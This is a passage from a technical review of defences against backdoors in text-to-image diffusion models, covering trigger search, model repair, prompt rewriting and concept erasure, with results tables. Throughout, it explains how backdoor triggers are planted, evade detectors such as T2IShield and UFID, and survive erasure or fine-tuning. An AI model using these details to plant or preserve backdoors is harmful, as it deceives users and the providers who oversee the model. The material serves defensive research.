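4. Split that half into "a calm" and "lake latte", then split "lake latte" into single words, until only "latte" is left.

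The search uses CLIP to compare each image with the first one and keeps a half if the similarity is above 0.85. If neither half passes, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. On 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts, the search had an F1 score of 0.86. It took about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 seconds to generate one image.

The method suits a one-word trigger that replaces the whole scene. In the experiments, the search always continued down to a single token, so it could split a trigger that needs both "latte" and "coffee". The search should also have trouble with a backdoor that only adds a patch in the corner. If the boat prompt produces a boat with a patch, "a small boat on" will produce a similar picture without the patch, and the search may settle on "boat" instead of the trigger.

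### Editing out the trigger

After finding the trigger, *T2IShield* edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. It tested two existing concept-editing methods. UCE changes the key and value matrices in the denoiser, and Refact changes the text encoder. The table gives their average results over eight triggers per attack. Similarity, measured with CLIP, compares the repaired model's image with the image for the same prompt without the trigger.

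| Method | Rickrolling: ASR | Rickrolling: similarity | VillanDiffusion: ASR | VillanDiffusion: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Refact | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

UCE stopped every Rickrolling backdoor but barely raised the pictures' average similarity to the clean ones, which was 0.52 before the repair. It did not change the success rate of three VillanDiffusion triggers: "coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty". *T2IShield* suggests that meaningless tokens are easier to edit in the text encoder than in cross-attention, which would explain why Refact did better.

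Refact succeeds against VillanDiffusion without changing the denoiser, so the backdoored weights that VillanDiffusion put there remain. The edited encoder no longer produces the embeddings that activate them, but a user who put the standard CLIP encoder back would probably revive the backdoor.

### When the search picks the wrong word

*T2IShield* claims to disable 99% of triggered prompts, but that figure applies only to triggers it has already located correctly. If the search picks "boat" instead of the trigger "latte", the edit makes the model treat "boat" like an empty prompt and leaves the backdoor in place.

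Distillation would fail in a similar way. In SKD-CAG, the repairer deletes the supposed trigger from the teacher's prompt. If they delete "boat" but the real trigger is "latte", the teacher still draws the cat, and so does the student. Training doesn't remove the backdoor because it affects both outputs in the same way. The student learns only to ignore "boat", which causes any remaining difference between them.

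Missing part of the trigger may do less harm than including a word that isn't part of it, since SKD-CAG worked with only one word of a two-word trigger in the one experiment that tested this.

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested *T2IShield* as a complete defence and got much worse results than the original paper. Across nine triggers in short prompts, the average attack success rate was 69% with the defence and 95% without it. Even Rickrolling, one of the two attacks that *T2IShield* was designed around, succeeded on 52% of prompts with one trigger and 71% with another. Chew and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they don't report how many failures came from detection, the search or the edit. One of their examples looks like a search error, though. The prompt asked for people skiing, with the trigger "sks" at the end, and after the repair there were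 no people in the picture.

### A more accurate search

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) introduces NDDL, a defence that finds triggers more reliably. NDDL trains a small network on clean prompts to predict how image generation normally proceeds from one step to the next, using a summary of the cross-attention weights, the latent and the predicted noise. For a new prompt, it averages the prediction errors over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the anomaly score $S(p)$.

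To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, NDDL replaces each token with several words that carry little meaning, such as "a", "the" and "with". It then computes how much the anomaly score falls:

$$C_i=S(p)-\operatorname{median}_{v}\,S\bigl(p^{(i\to v)}\bigr)$$

Here $p^{(i\to v)}$ is the prompt with token $i$ replaced by the word $v$. Suppose the boat prompt has a score of 5.0. If replacing "latte" with three other words gives scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, the median is 1.1, so the score falls by 3.9. If replacing "boat" gives 4.8, 4.9 and 5.1, the score falls by only 0.1. NDDL labels a token as part of the trigger when the fall exceeds a threshold. The median reduces the effect of a replacement word that happens to disturb the model on its own.

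NDDL can label several tokens, so the trigger doesn't have to be a single word. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.5 in which each method identified every trigger token.

| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 86.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| "cool car" | 81.3 | 96.8 | 98.5 |
| Cyrillic "o" | 89.2 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| "I like this photo." | 73.8 | 81.5 | 89.2 |

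The sentence trigger is the hardest for all three methods. NDDL replaces one token at a time, and the sentence may still activate the backdoor with one word changed, in which case the score would hardly fall. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, which use transformers instead of U-Nets as denoisers, NDDL found the full trigger in about 87% of prompts.

As defined, this measure doesn't penalise a method for also labelling non-trigger words as triggers, and such false positives matter for a repair. NDDL's AUROC, which does depend on the scores of non-trigger words, was between 88.8% and 99.1% on the same four triggers.

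NDDL also detected triggered prompts with 96.8% to 99.0% accuracy across five attacks. In the same comparison, *T2IShield* scored about 85% on EvilEdit, but Wang and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing on that attack. The tests must differ in some important way, so NDDL's high scores may not hold in other tests.

NDDL doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor remains after the search. But NDDL can find the trigger that SKD-CAG needs, so the two could be combined, though no published work appears to have tried this. Someone repairing a model could also compare the triggers NDDL finds in several flagged prompts. If NDDL finds a sentence trigger 89.2% of the time and its errors are independent, it would be right on at least two out of three prompts about 97% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because prompts with the same trigger are likely to cause similar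 errors.

The main drawback is computing time. With nine replacement words, a ten-word prompt needs about 90 extra runs of the model. That would be too slow for every prompt a service receives, but practical for a few flagged ones.

### Repairing without finding the trigger

Wang and colleagues avoid the search by training on the whole flagged prompt. Their repair, TNC-Detox, works as follows:

1. Start with one prompt that the detector has flagged.
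2. Ask a language model, DeepSeek-R1, for 100 longer versions of it. Each version must contain the original prompt word for word, with new details only before or after it. The trigger therefore stays intact, wherever it is.
3. Generate an image from each version with a reference model that behaves normally on the flagged prompt, and another with the suspect model.
4. Add the same random noise to both images in a pair.
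5. Train the suspect model on these noisy images with two losses, using only the denoising steps where the detector found anomalies.

Let $z^{\text{ref}}_t$ and $z^{\text{sus}}_t$ be the noisy latents of the reference model's image and the suspect model's image, and let $c_\rho$ be the embeddings of the longer prompt. The losses are

$$L_{\text{ref}}=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c_\rho)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2$$

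$$L_{\text{sep}}=\cos\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c_\rho),\;\epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{sus}}_t,t,c_\rho)\bigr)$$

and the total is $L_{\text{ref}}+0.1\,L_{\text{sep}}$.

The first loss trains the model to remove noise correctly from the reference image. The second lowers the cosine similarity between the model's predictions for the reference image and for its own image, which contains the backdoor target. Both images contain the same noise, so correct predictions would be identical and have a cosine similarity of 1. Lowering the similarity therefore makes the model worse at drawing the backdoor target.

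In a two-number example, the noise is (1, 0) and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for both images. $L_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.02 and the cosine is 1, so the total is 0.12. If the prediction changes to (1, 0) for the reference image and (0, 1) for the suspect image, the total falls to 0. The model now removes noise correctly from the clean reference image but not from the attacker's image.

The second loss can also do damage because it applies to the whole image, and with a patch backdoor, most of the suspect model's image is exactly what the user requested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this loss may reduce image quality. They give it a small weight and restrict the training to the first 20% of the denoising process for the patch backdoors and the first 60% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. The repair takes 50 training steps, or about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

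### How well the repair works

Wang and colleagues tested TNC-Detox on four backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4: EvilEdit, DreamBooth and two patch backdoors. The table gives averages over the four. FID compares each model's images with those of a clean reference model.

| Model | ASR | FID, clean prompts | FID, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.849 | 42.89 | 106.07 |
| Refact | 0.485 | 43.02 | 98.01 |
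| UCE | 0.232 | 90.21 | 99.79 |
| TNC-Detox, first loss only | 0.392 | 42.01 | 65.64 |
| TNC-Detox, all denoising steps | 0.297 | 43.48 | 57.65 |
| TNC-Detox | 0.015 | 42.40 | 47.99 |

TNC-Detox has by far the lowest attack success rate, and its average FID on clean prompts is slightly better than without a repair. The average improved only because DreamBooth's FID fell from 54.80 to 35.11. FID got worse for the other three backdoors, rising from 36.28 to 44.36 for EvilEdit and by about four and five points for the two patches.

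DreamBooth probably improved because its training had moved the model away from ordinary Stable Diffusion, and the reference images moved it back. The same effect could undo a provider's own fine-tuning.

The only related test checked whether a model repaired after a patch attack could still draw in three well-known styles. An automated judge found Van Gogh's style in 91% of images, down from 94%. The losses for Picasso and ukiyo-e, a Japanese print style, were similarly small. These styles were already in Stable Diffusion, so the test doesn't show whether the repair preserves abilities a provider has added.

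UCE reduced the success rate to below 0.01 for three backdoors but left DreamBooth at 0.914. On the patch backdoor triggered by a sentence, UCE did as well as TNC-Detox, with a success rate of 0.001 and almost the same FID on clean prompts. Its average FID is high mainly because it badly damaged the models with the zero-width space and EvilEdit backdoors.

Refact did much worse here than in *T2IShield*'s tests. It almost eliminated the backdoor triggered by a zero-width space, but the success rates of the other three triggers, which have more than one token, stayed between 0.373 and 0.817. Nearly all the triggers in *T2IShield*'s experiments were single characters or words.

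Wang and colleagues compare their repair only with Refact, UCE and versions of itself. They don't test SKD-CAG, which they describe as a method for known triggers. SKD-CAG and their repair both have near-perfect results on patch backdoors, but the experiments used different triggers and different ways of judging the images, so there is no evidence that either method removes backdoors better when the trigger is known.

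### Why training on selected steps helps

Much of the benefit of training on only some denoising steps may come from concentrating the training there. If 50 training steps are spread evenly over the whole denoising process, only about ten fall in its first 20%. Wang and colleagues trained for longer over the whole process to remove the patch backdoor triggered by a sentence. The backdoor's success rate fell from 0.418 after 50 training steps to 0.052 after 100 and 0.003 after 200. With 200 training steps, about 40 would have fallen in the first 20%, close to the 50 that TNC-Detox uses there. But FID on clean prompts had risen to 50.62, compared with 46.62 for TNC-Detox, so the extra training on other steps worsened FID without much benefit.

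The best denoising steps for removing a backdoor may not be the best for detecting it. NDDL was worst at detecting BadT2I backdoors in the first 15 of 50 steps and best in the next 15, while TNC-Detox removed two BadT2I patches by training on only the first ten steps. This may be because a change made in the early steps becomes easier to detect as the image develops.

In these experiments, Wang and colleagues chose the range of steps for each attack from the anomalies across many prompts. A provider with a single flagged prompt would have to choose the range from that prompt's anomalies alone, and might choose a less suitable one.

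### What the repair still depends on

TNC-Detox can remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, but it needs one prompt that contains the trigger. The detector can therefore miss many triggered prompts without preventing the repair, as long as it catches one. A backdoor that nobody activates while the detector is running will stay in the model. If an attacker has planted several backdoors, the provider may need to catch a prompt for each one.

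A false alarm could also damage the model. If the flagged prompt has no trigger, the suspect model's images are normal, and the second loss trains the model to draw normal images badly. A provider can reduce this risk by looking at the images before training.

The longer prompts create a similar problem. Chew and colleagues found that EvilEdit almost never worked when they added its trigger to an ordinary caption. Some of the 100 longer prompts may therefore fail to activate the backdoor, in which case the "suspect" image would show what the user asked for. TNC-Detox has no step for discarding these pairs. This might partly explain why EvilEdit had the highest remaining success rate, 0.04, though it was also the least reliable backdoor to begin with.

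Wang and colleagues also repaired four backdoored versions of SDXL, with Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the reference model:

| Backdoor in SDXL | ASR before | ASR after | Clean FID before | Clean FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, zero-width space | 1.000 | 0.000 | 58.50 | 64.85 |
| Patch, sentence | 1.000 | 0.000 | 63.64 | 65.18 |
| EvilEdit | 0.651 | 0.055 | 58.84 | 62.28 |
| DreamBooth | 0.986 | 0.025 | 60.98 | 61.04 |

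The repair almost eliminated the backdoors in SDXL, but FID on clean prompts rose every time. The comparison images apparently came from version 1.4 again, so these scores are a poor measure of SDXL's own quality. If SDXL's images became worse in ways that made them more like version 1.4's, its score could improve. The experiment also has no results for other repairs on SDXL.

Wang and colleagues tested the repair only on backdoors in the denoiser, not on Rickrolling or any other attack on the text encoder. They also tested whether repeating the trigger could revive a repaired backdoor. With five zero-width spaces in one prompt, the patch appeared in only about 0.1% of images.

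### Changing the prompt instead

A user who can't change the model's weights can try to disrupt the trigger in the prompt. In 2024, Chew and colleagues proposed a simple program that replaces look-alike characters with ordinary Latin letters, substitutes synonyms or translations for some words, and then adds or deletes a few letters at random. For example, "beautiful car" might become "beautifl car", which still produces a car but no longer matches the trigger.

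The tests covered two triggers for each of three attacks. The success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.00 for all the Rickrolling and Textual Inversion triggers. VillanDiffusion was harder to stop, with success rates of 0.28 for "latte coffee" and 0.30 for "mignneko". FID on clean captions improved, but FID would not reveal whether a changed letter had altered a caption's meaning. The same team later pointed out that changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan".

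The team's later method, PEPPER, addresses a more basic problem, which is that replacing words with synonyms doesn't avoid every backdoor. It works against Textual Inversion, which affects only its new token. But EvilEdit changes matrices that process every word, so phrases close in meaning to the trigger can also activate the backdoor. When Chew and colleagues replaced "beautiful cat" with "pretty neko", the model still drew a zebra. For another EvilEdit trigger, "mb pen", replacing every word that had a synonym left the attack's success rate at 1.00.

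PEPPER uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite the prompt so that it describes a similar-looking image but has a different meaning. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". The language model also adds small details to lengthen the prompt, because some backdoors work less well in long prompts. Chew and colleagues suggest that the extra words compete with the trigger for attention. If every token had equal weight, a trigger would get one fifth of the attention in a five-token prompt and one twentieth in a twenty-token prompt. This is only a rough explanation, since Stable Diffusion 1.x pads all prompts to the same length and a strong trigger gets more than an equal share.

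The table shows how PEPPER affects the success rate, as measured with CLIP. Short prompts are phrases such as "a photo of" plus the trigger, and long prompts are ordinary photo captions with the trigger added.

| Attack and trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, U+0B20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Rickrolling, U+0585 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
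| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

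PEPPER works very well against Rickrolling and Textual Inversion, which both act through the text encoder. It fails on "latte coffee", probably because VillanDiffusion has linked a wide range of coffee-like descriptions to the attacker's picture. The low EvilEdit scores in long prompts can't be used to judge PEPPER, because the backdoor hardly worked in those prompts even without a defence. Qwen3-8B, a smaller language model that anyone can download, gave similar results on long prompts.

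Combining PEPPER with UFID, which blocks suspicious prompts, defends against the coffee trigger. Chew and colleagues report that this combination reduced the success rate to zero on all short prompts, but that result is based on GPT-4o's classification of the images. Measured with CLIP, the success rate was still 30% for the "beautiful cat" prompts. When UFID blocks a prompt, the user also gets no image.

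PEPPER rewrites every prompt, even those without a trigger, so users may get pictures that differ from what they had in mind. For the Rickrolling models, FID on clean short prompts rose from 12.71 to 27.03. Chew and colleagues attribute such increases mostly to harmless changes of style. But a language model can also rewrite a meaningless trigger as if it meant something. It turned "a photo of sks" into a description of sporting rifles, presumably because SKS is the name of a rifle.

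PEPPER leaves the backdoor in the model, so anyone who runs the model without PEPPER is exposed again. Chew and colleagues accept this because they designed PEPPER for people who can't inspect or change the weights, such as customers of an online image service.

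## Where does distillation-based removal fail?

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested SKD-CAG on two backdoors in the denoiser of Stable Diffusion v1.4, both with triggers that added nothing to the user's request. The method's assumptions may not hold in other settings. Most of the failures in this section are predictions, because the experiments that measured failures tested other methods, mainly concept erasure.

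### When the teacher is damaged

SKD-CAG assumes that a tampered model still draws clean prompts correctly. This may be false if the attack changed the text encoder. With $E$ for the clean encoder, $\tilde E$ for the tampered one and $\epsilon_T$ for an untouched denoiser, the teacher's prediction for a clean prompt $p$ is wrong by

$$\epsilon_T(z_t,t,\tilde E(p))-\epsilon_T(z_t,t,E(p))$$

A student that copies the teacher perfectly makes the same error on the triggered prompt, and longer training can't reduce it.

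Chen and Zhu measured damage of this kind with a backdoor whose target was black-and-white pictures. Their tampered model drew a colour picture for "a black and white photo of a cat". Adding the trigger "6" to that prompt would probably turn the picture black and white, as the user wanted. After self-distillation, the student should instead copy the teacher's colour picture. This would count as a success under removal accuracy, because a colour picture shows no sign of the backdoor.

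The repair wouldn't help prompts without the trigger either. Their embeddings stay the same because SKD-CAG doesn't change the encoder. The denoiser could learn to compensate, but the teacher's outputs include no examples of the correct pictures.

Training only the denoiser causes another problem with target-prompt attacks such as Rickrolling, where the encoder gives very different triggered prompts nearly the same embeddings. Suppose a boat prompt and a dog prompt have identical embeddings once they contain the trigger, and the teacher's clean predictions for one entry are 1.0 for the boat and 0.2 for the dog. The student can't tell the prompts apart, so it minimises the squared error by predicting the average, 0.6, which is wrong for both. In general, the best it can do is

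$$\epsilon_S(z_t,t,c_\rho)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\epsilon_T(z_t,t,c)\mid z_t,t,c_\rho\bigr]$$

The noisy latent $z_t$ can help the student in later steps, when a boat or a dog is already visible, but it helps very little in the first steps, which determine the layout. The student may also stop drawing Rick Astley when users ask for him by name, because their prompts have almost the same embeddings as triggered prompts. Real triggered embeddings differ slightly from one another, so the repair might partly work.

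An attack through training data can also damage the teacher. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a dataset in which 1% of the examples linked a trigger to a celebrity. On prompts without the trigger, a classifier's recognition rate for other celebrities fell from 91.6% to 77.0%, even though FID improved from 39.78 to 37.79. Braun and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few pictures of people. A student that learned from this model could not recover the lost faces.

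### When the trigger is part of the request

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues argue that triggers are usually irrelevant to the rest of the prompt, so deleting them doesn't change what the model should draw. Wang and colleagues object that some backdoors replace the meaning of an ordinary word. If an attack makes "dog" produce a zebra, unlearning the link can also remove the model's ability to draw a dog. They direct this criticism at several methods, including SKD-CAG, which they didn't test.

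In their EvilEdit experiment, the trigger was "beautiful dog" and the target was a zebra. To repair the model with self-distillation, someone has to decide what to give the teacher when the student's prompt is "a beautiful dog on a beach":

| Teacher's prompt | Likely picture | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "a beautiful dog on a beach" | A zebra | The student learns nothing |
| "a on a beach" | A beach | The dog disappears |
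| "a dog on a beach" | A dog | "Beautiful" may lose its effect in other prompts |
| "a pretty dog on a beach" | A dog or a zebra | The backdoor may respond to synonyms |
| "a beautiful poodle on a beach" | A poodle | The student may draw a poodle for every beautiful dog |

The third prompt looks best if "dog" alone still produces a dog, which the repairer can check by generating a few images. This prompt treats "beautiful" as the whole trigger. The training should also include clean prompts such as "a beautiful castle", so the student doesn't learn to ignore the word everywhere.

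Synonyms of the trigger need the same check. In PEPPER's tests, a model backdoored with the trigger "beautiful cat" still drew a zebra for "pretty neko".

The attention loss can also conflict with the noise-prediction loss. If the repairer labels both "beautiful" and "dog" as trigger tokens and uses a black image as the target for their attention maps, the noise-prediction loss trains the student to draw a dog while the attention loss trains it to ignore the word "dog". The repairer should use the black image only for "beautiful" and match the student's map for "dog" to the teacher's map for the same word.

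When the trigger is "dog" alone, as in TWIST, no part of it can be left in the teacher's prompt. The repairer could instead use a different breed name in each training example and start from a noisy picture of that breed. The student would then learn to associate "dog" with a mixture of breeds, which would restore much of the word's meaning. However, the mixture would depend on the repairer's list, and the attack may have affected some breed names too.

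Wang and colleagues address this problem with a reference image from another model, which receives the full prompt and draws a dog. Their repair nearly eliminated the zebras and lowered FID on triggered prompts from 134 to 60. UCE, which made "beautiful dog" equivalent to an empty prompt, also stopped the zebras, but FID on triggered prompts was still 116. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that UCE had destroyed the phrase's original meaning. But UCE also raised FID on clean prompts from 36 to 112, so it had damaged the model much more widely. Using a classifier to check the pictures for dogs would show more clearly whether the phrase had kept its meaning.

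The objection therefore applies most strongly to methods that delete or blank out the trigger. Distillation can restore the trigger's original meaning if whoever repairs the model finds a prompt or a second model that still expresses it.

### Triggers without fixed wording

SKD-CAG also requires a trigger that the repairer can locate in the text. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from February 2026, describes a backdoor, SemBD, that responds to a combination of meanings, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The user can write "kitty" for "cat" or "pursued" for "chased" and still activate it. The attacker used 11 versions of the trigger sentence in training, and the backdoor then worked on all 100 new versions written by GPT-5.

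Leaving out part of the scene from the prompt usually prevents the backdoor from activating. The table gives the percentage of incomplete prompts that still produced the target.

| Missing element | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0 | 37.8 |
| Action | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| Object | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene | 17.8 | 30.0 |

These figures suggest that if a repairer tried to clean the teacher's prompt by deleting the garden, the teacher would still draw the target fairly often. Deleting the butterfly would work better, but the student would then learn to leave out something the user asked for.

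The experiments tested four detectors. The first column below is for a model without a backdoor, so it presumably shows each detector's false alarm rate. The other columns show the percentage of triggered prompts each detector caught, first with SemBD's usual multi-object targets and then with a single-object target.

| Detector | No backdoor | SemBD | SemBD, single object |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8 | 12.0 | 34.0 |
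| UFID | 18.7 | 20.1 | 15.7 |
| T2IShield, simpler test | 11.4 | 25.8 | 100 |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 5.4 | 2.0 | 98.0 |

NaviT2I and UFID flagged SemBD's prompts hardly more often than those of an untampered model. T2IShield caught nearly every SemBD prompt when the target was a single object, so SemBD evades it mainly through the choice of target rather than the flexible wording of the trigger. The tests didn't include GrainPS, TNC-Detect or NDDL.

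The backdoor also survived ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, with a success rate that stayed above 90%. Pruning, which removes some of the model's weights, stopped the backdoor but made images from clean prompts much worse. With 30% of the weights removed, the attack still worked on 97% of prompts. With 50% removed, the success rate fell to zero, but FID on clean prompts doubled from 23.83 to 47.53.

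The main experiments don't include any repair by unlearning or distillation, so how SemBD would respond to one is a matter of prediction. A repairer who knew only one wording might correct that wording and miss others. However, the property that lets the backdoor spread across wordings could also help spread the repair. If $c$ and $c'$ are the embeddings of two prompts of the same length, their keys satisfy

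$$\lVert W_Kc-W_Kc'\rVert_F\le\lVert W_K\rVert_F\,\lVert c-c'\rVert_F$$

so prompts with similar embeddings get similar keys. The same holds for values. Because the inequality applies to any matrix, it also applies to a repaired one. Training on a varied set of trigger sentences, perhaps about as many as the attacker used, might therefore correct many others.

The teacher would have to be a clean original or a reference model, since either can draw the cat and butterfly from the full sentence. The repairer would also need clean prompts that nearly match the trigger, so that the correction doesn't change the images those prompts produce. The attacker faced a similar problem, as SemBD's false activation rate on Stable Diffusion v1.5 rose from 3% to 78% without training on incomplete prompts.

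### Backdoors that survive concept erasure

Braun and colleagues studied erasing a concept from a model, which is a different task from removing a known trigger. Suppose a company wants its model to stop drawing the actor Morgan Freeman, but an attacker has already linked a random string to his face. If the company erases his name without knowing about the string, anyone who types the string can still generate pictures of him.

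They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Three were UCE, RECE and ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues. The fourth, MACE, trains small adapters to suppress the concept. The other two, Receler and AdvUnlearn, search for prompts that still produce the concept and train against them. The table shows the results for Braun and colleagues' most persistent attack, which changes weights throughout the denoiser. The first two result columns give the percentage of triggered prompts that produced the erased person or object. The last gives the number of exposed body parts in images from 931 prompts after sexual content was erased, first without the backdoor and then with it.

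| Erasure method | Celebrity | Object | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 82.5 | 94.2 | 83 → 897 |
| ESD | 55.0 | 70.8 | 197 → 820 |
| MACE | 49.2 | 73.5 | 45 → 315 |
| RECE | 79.7 | 94.4 | 52 → 819 |
| Receler | 19.0 | 34.9 | 34 → 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 57.1 | 61.6 | 18 → 38 |

After each of these erasures, the classifier recognised the celebrity in fewer than 9% of images when the prompt contained their real name. A company that tested only the name would therefore think the erasure had worked. Receler resisted the attack best, but on a model with no backdoor it reduced recognition of other celebrities from 91.6% to 67.4%.

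Whether a backdoor survives also depends on which part of the model it changes. Braun and colleagues tested a version of Rickrolling, which changes only the text encoder. After erasure with the five methods that edit the denoiser, the backdoor produced the erased celebrity less than 10% of the time. After AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder, it succeeded on 44% of celebrity prompts and 83% of object prompts. A likely reason is that the trigger and the real name produce similar embeddings, so a denoiser that no longer generates the person from the name won't do so from the trigger either. But editing the encoder's response to the name can leave its response to the trigger unchanged.

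This gives some hope that repairing the denoiser can stop an encoder-side backdoor, but the two tasks tolerate different side effects. Here, the company wants the model to lose the target, whereas someone removing a black-and-white backdoor wants users to still be able to request black-and-white pictures.

In the other study of this kind, the trigger is a pattern in the input picture rather than text. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Huang, Xiong and colleagues, examines models that alter a picture according to a written instruction. It tests whether the trigger can bring back Van Gogh's style or dogs after three methods have erased them, and compares the backdoor with an existing attack that uses adversarial prompts. Each cell in the table gives the backdoor's success rate, then the prompt attack's, in per cent.

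| Model and erased concept | ESD | EraseDiff | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, Van Gogh | 91 / 91 | 85 / 84 | 82 / 79 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, dogs | 55 / 43 | 35 / 35 | 23 / 22 |
| SDXL, Van Gogh | 84 / 88 | 84 / 84 | 72 / 72 |
| SDXL, dogs | 39 / 33 | 32 / 30 | 16 / 15 |

The backdoor beat the prompt attack by more than six percentage points in only one of the 12 comparisons. These results suggest more strongly that the erasure methods leave concepts behind than that backdoors are especially hard to unlearn. Longer erasure with ESD weakened the backdoor, but in some cases it still succeeded more than half the time.

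The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing. With $\hat\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, $\theta_u$ for the weights afterwards and $\tilde x$ for an input with the trigger, it defines the residual influence as

$$\Delta_\tau=L(\tilde x;\theta_u)-L(\tilde x;\hat\theta)$$

and takes a larger absolute value to mean a stronger surviving backdoor. But if unlearning had no effect on the backdoor at all, the two losses would be equal and $\Delta_\tau$ would be zero. The quantity seems to measure how much unlearning changed the model's response to the trigger, not how much of the backdoor survived.

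Huang and colleagues also compared noise predictions on triggered inputs. The unlearned model's predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.978 to the poisoned model's, compared with 0.854 between the poisoned model's and a clean model's. They attribute the high similarity to incomplete unlearning. However, the unlearned model started as a copy of the poisoned one, so some similarity would be expected anyway.

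Neither study tests SKD-CAG or trains a model on the trigger it should ignore. The results don't contradict SKD-CAG's high removal accuracy, but they suggest a limit to what it shows. Removing one trigger tests only one way of reaching the target, and an attacker may have planted others.

### Newer models with joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX don't have the separate cross-attention layers whose maps SKD-CAG compares. They have transformers in place of the U-Net, and their attention layers process text and image together. Each image position divides its attention among all the words and all the other image positions:

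$$M_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\in\text{text}}e^{s_{ik}}+\sum_{l\in\text{image}}e^{s_{il}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score between image position $i$ and token $j$. A repairer can still extract a map for each word, but the map's values will be much smaller. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image positions plus the text, so the average weight is about 55 times smaller than with the 77 tokens of Stable Diffusion 1.x. If the differences between maps shrink in proportion, their squares shrink by a factor of about 3,000. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the attention loss would then have almost no influence, so the repairer would need to rescale it.

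Joint attention also gives the trigger more ways to affect the image. A U-Net uses the same text embeddings in every layer, but these transformers update each word's vector from layer to layer. The trigger can therefore pass information to "castle" in an early layer, and "castle" can pass it to the image in a later one, even if the image never attends to the trigger directly. Both models also feed a single vector that summarises the prompt into their layers outside attention, so attention maps can't show its effect.

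These problems don't apply to every transformer. PixArt-α keeps separate cross-attention layers, so the original attention loss should need fewer changes there.

The noise-prediction loss should be easier to transfer, because it compares only the final outputs. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, instead of the noise. With $v$ for this prediction, the loss becomes

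$$L_{\text{pred}}=\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(v_S(z_t,t,c_\rho),\,v_T(z_t,t,c)\bigr)$$

This is plain self-distillation, which in the original experiment removed triggers nearly as well as the full method. Braun and colleagues also mention GEM, a 2026 method that erases concepts by training such models to match a teacher's velocities. So these models can be trained with a teacher, though erasing a concept is a different task from removing a trigger.

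Experiments on the newer models cover related problems. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on Stable Diffusion 3 but ran their repair only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. Braun and colleagues applied two erasure methods to FLUX.1 [dev] after planting backdoors that linked a trigger to nudity. The table gives the number of exposed body parts in images from the same 931 prompts.

| Erasure method | No backdoor | Text encoder | Attention weights | Whole denoiser |
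|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 275 | 287 | 377 | 761 |
| UCE | 245 | 252 | 354 | 702 |

The backdoor that was spread throughout the denoiser again survived best. ESD trains the model with a frozen teacher, so these results show that one kind of distillation can leave a backdoor in a joint-attention model when training doesn't include the trigger. Even without a backdoor, the erased FLUX models produced images with more exposed body parts than the erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had 197 with ESD and 83 with UCE. Braun and colleagues conclude that erasure is less effective on FLUX, but the two models may also have produced different amounts of nudity before erasure.
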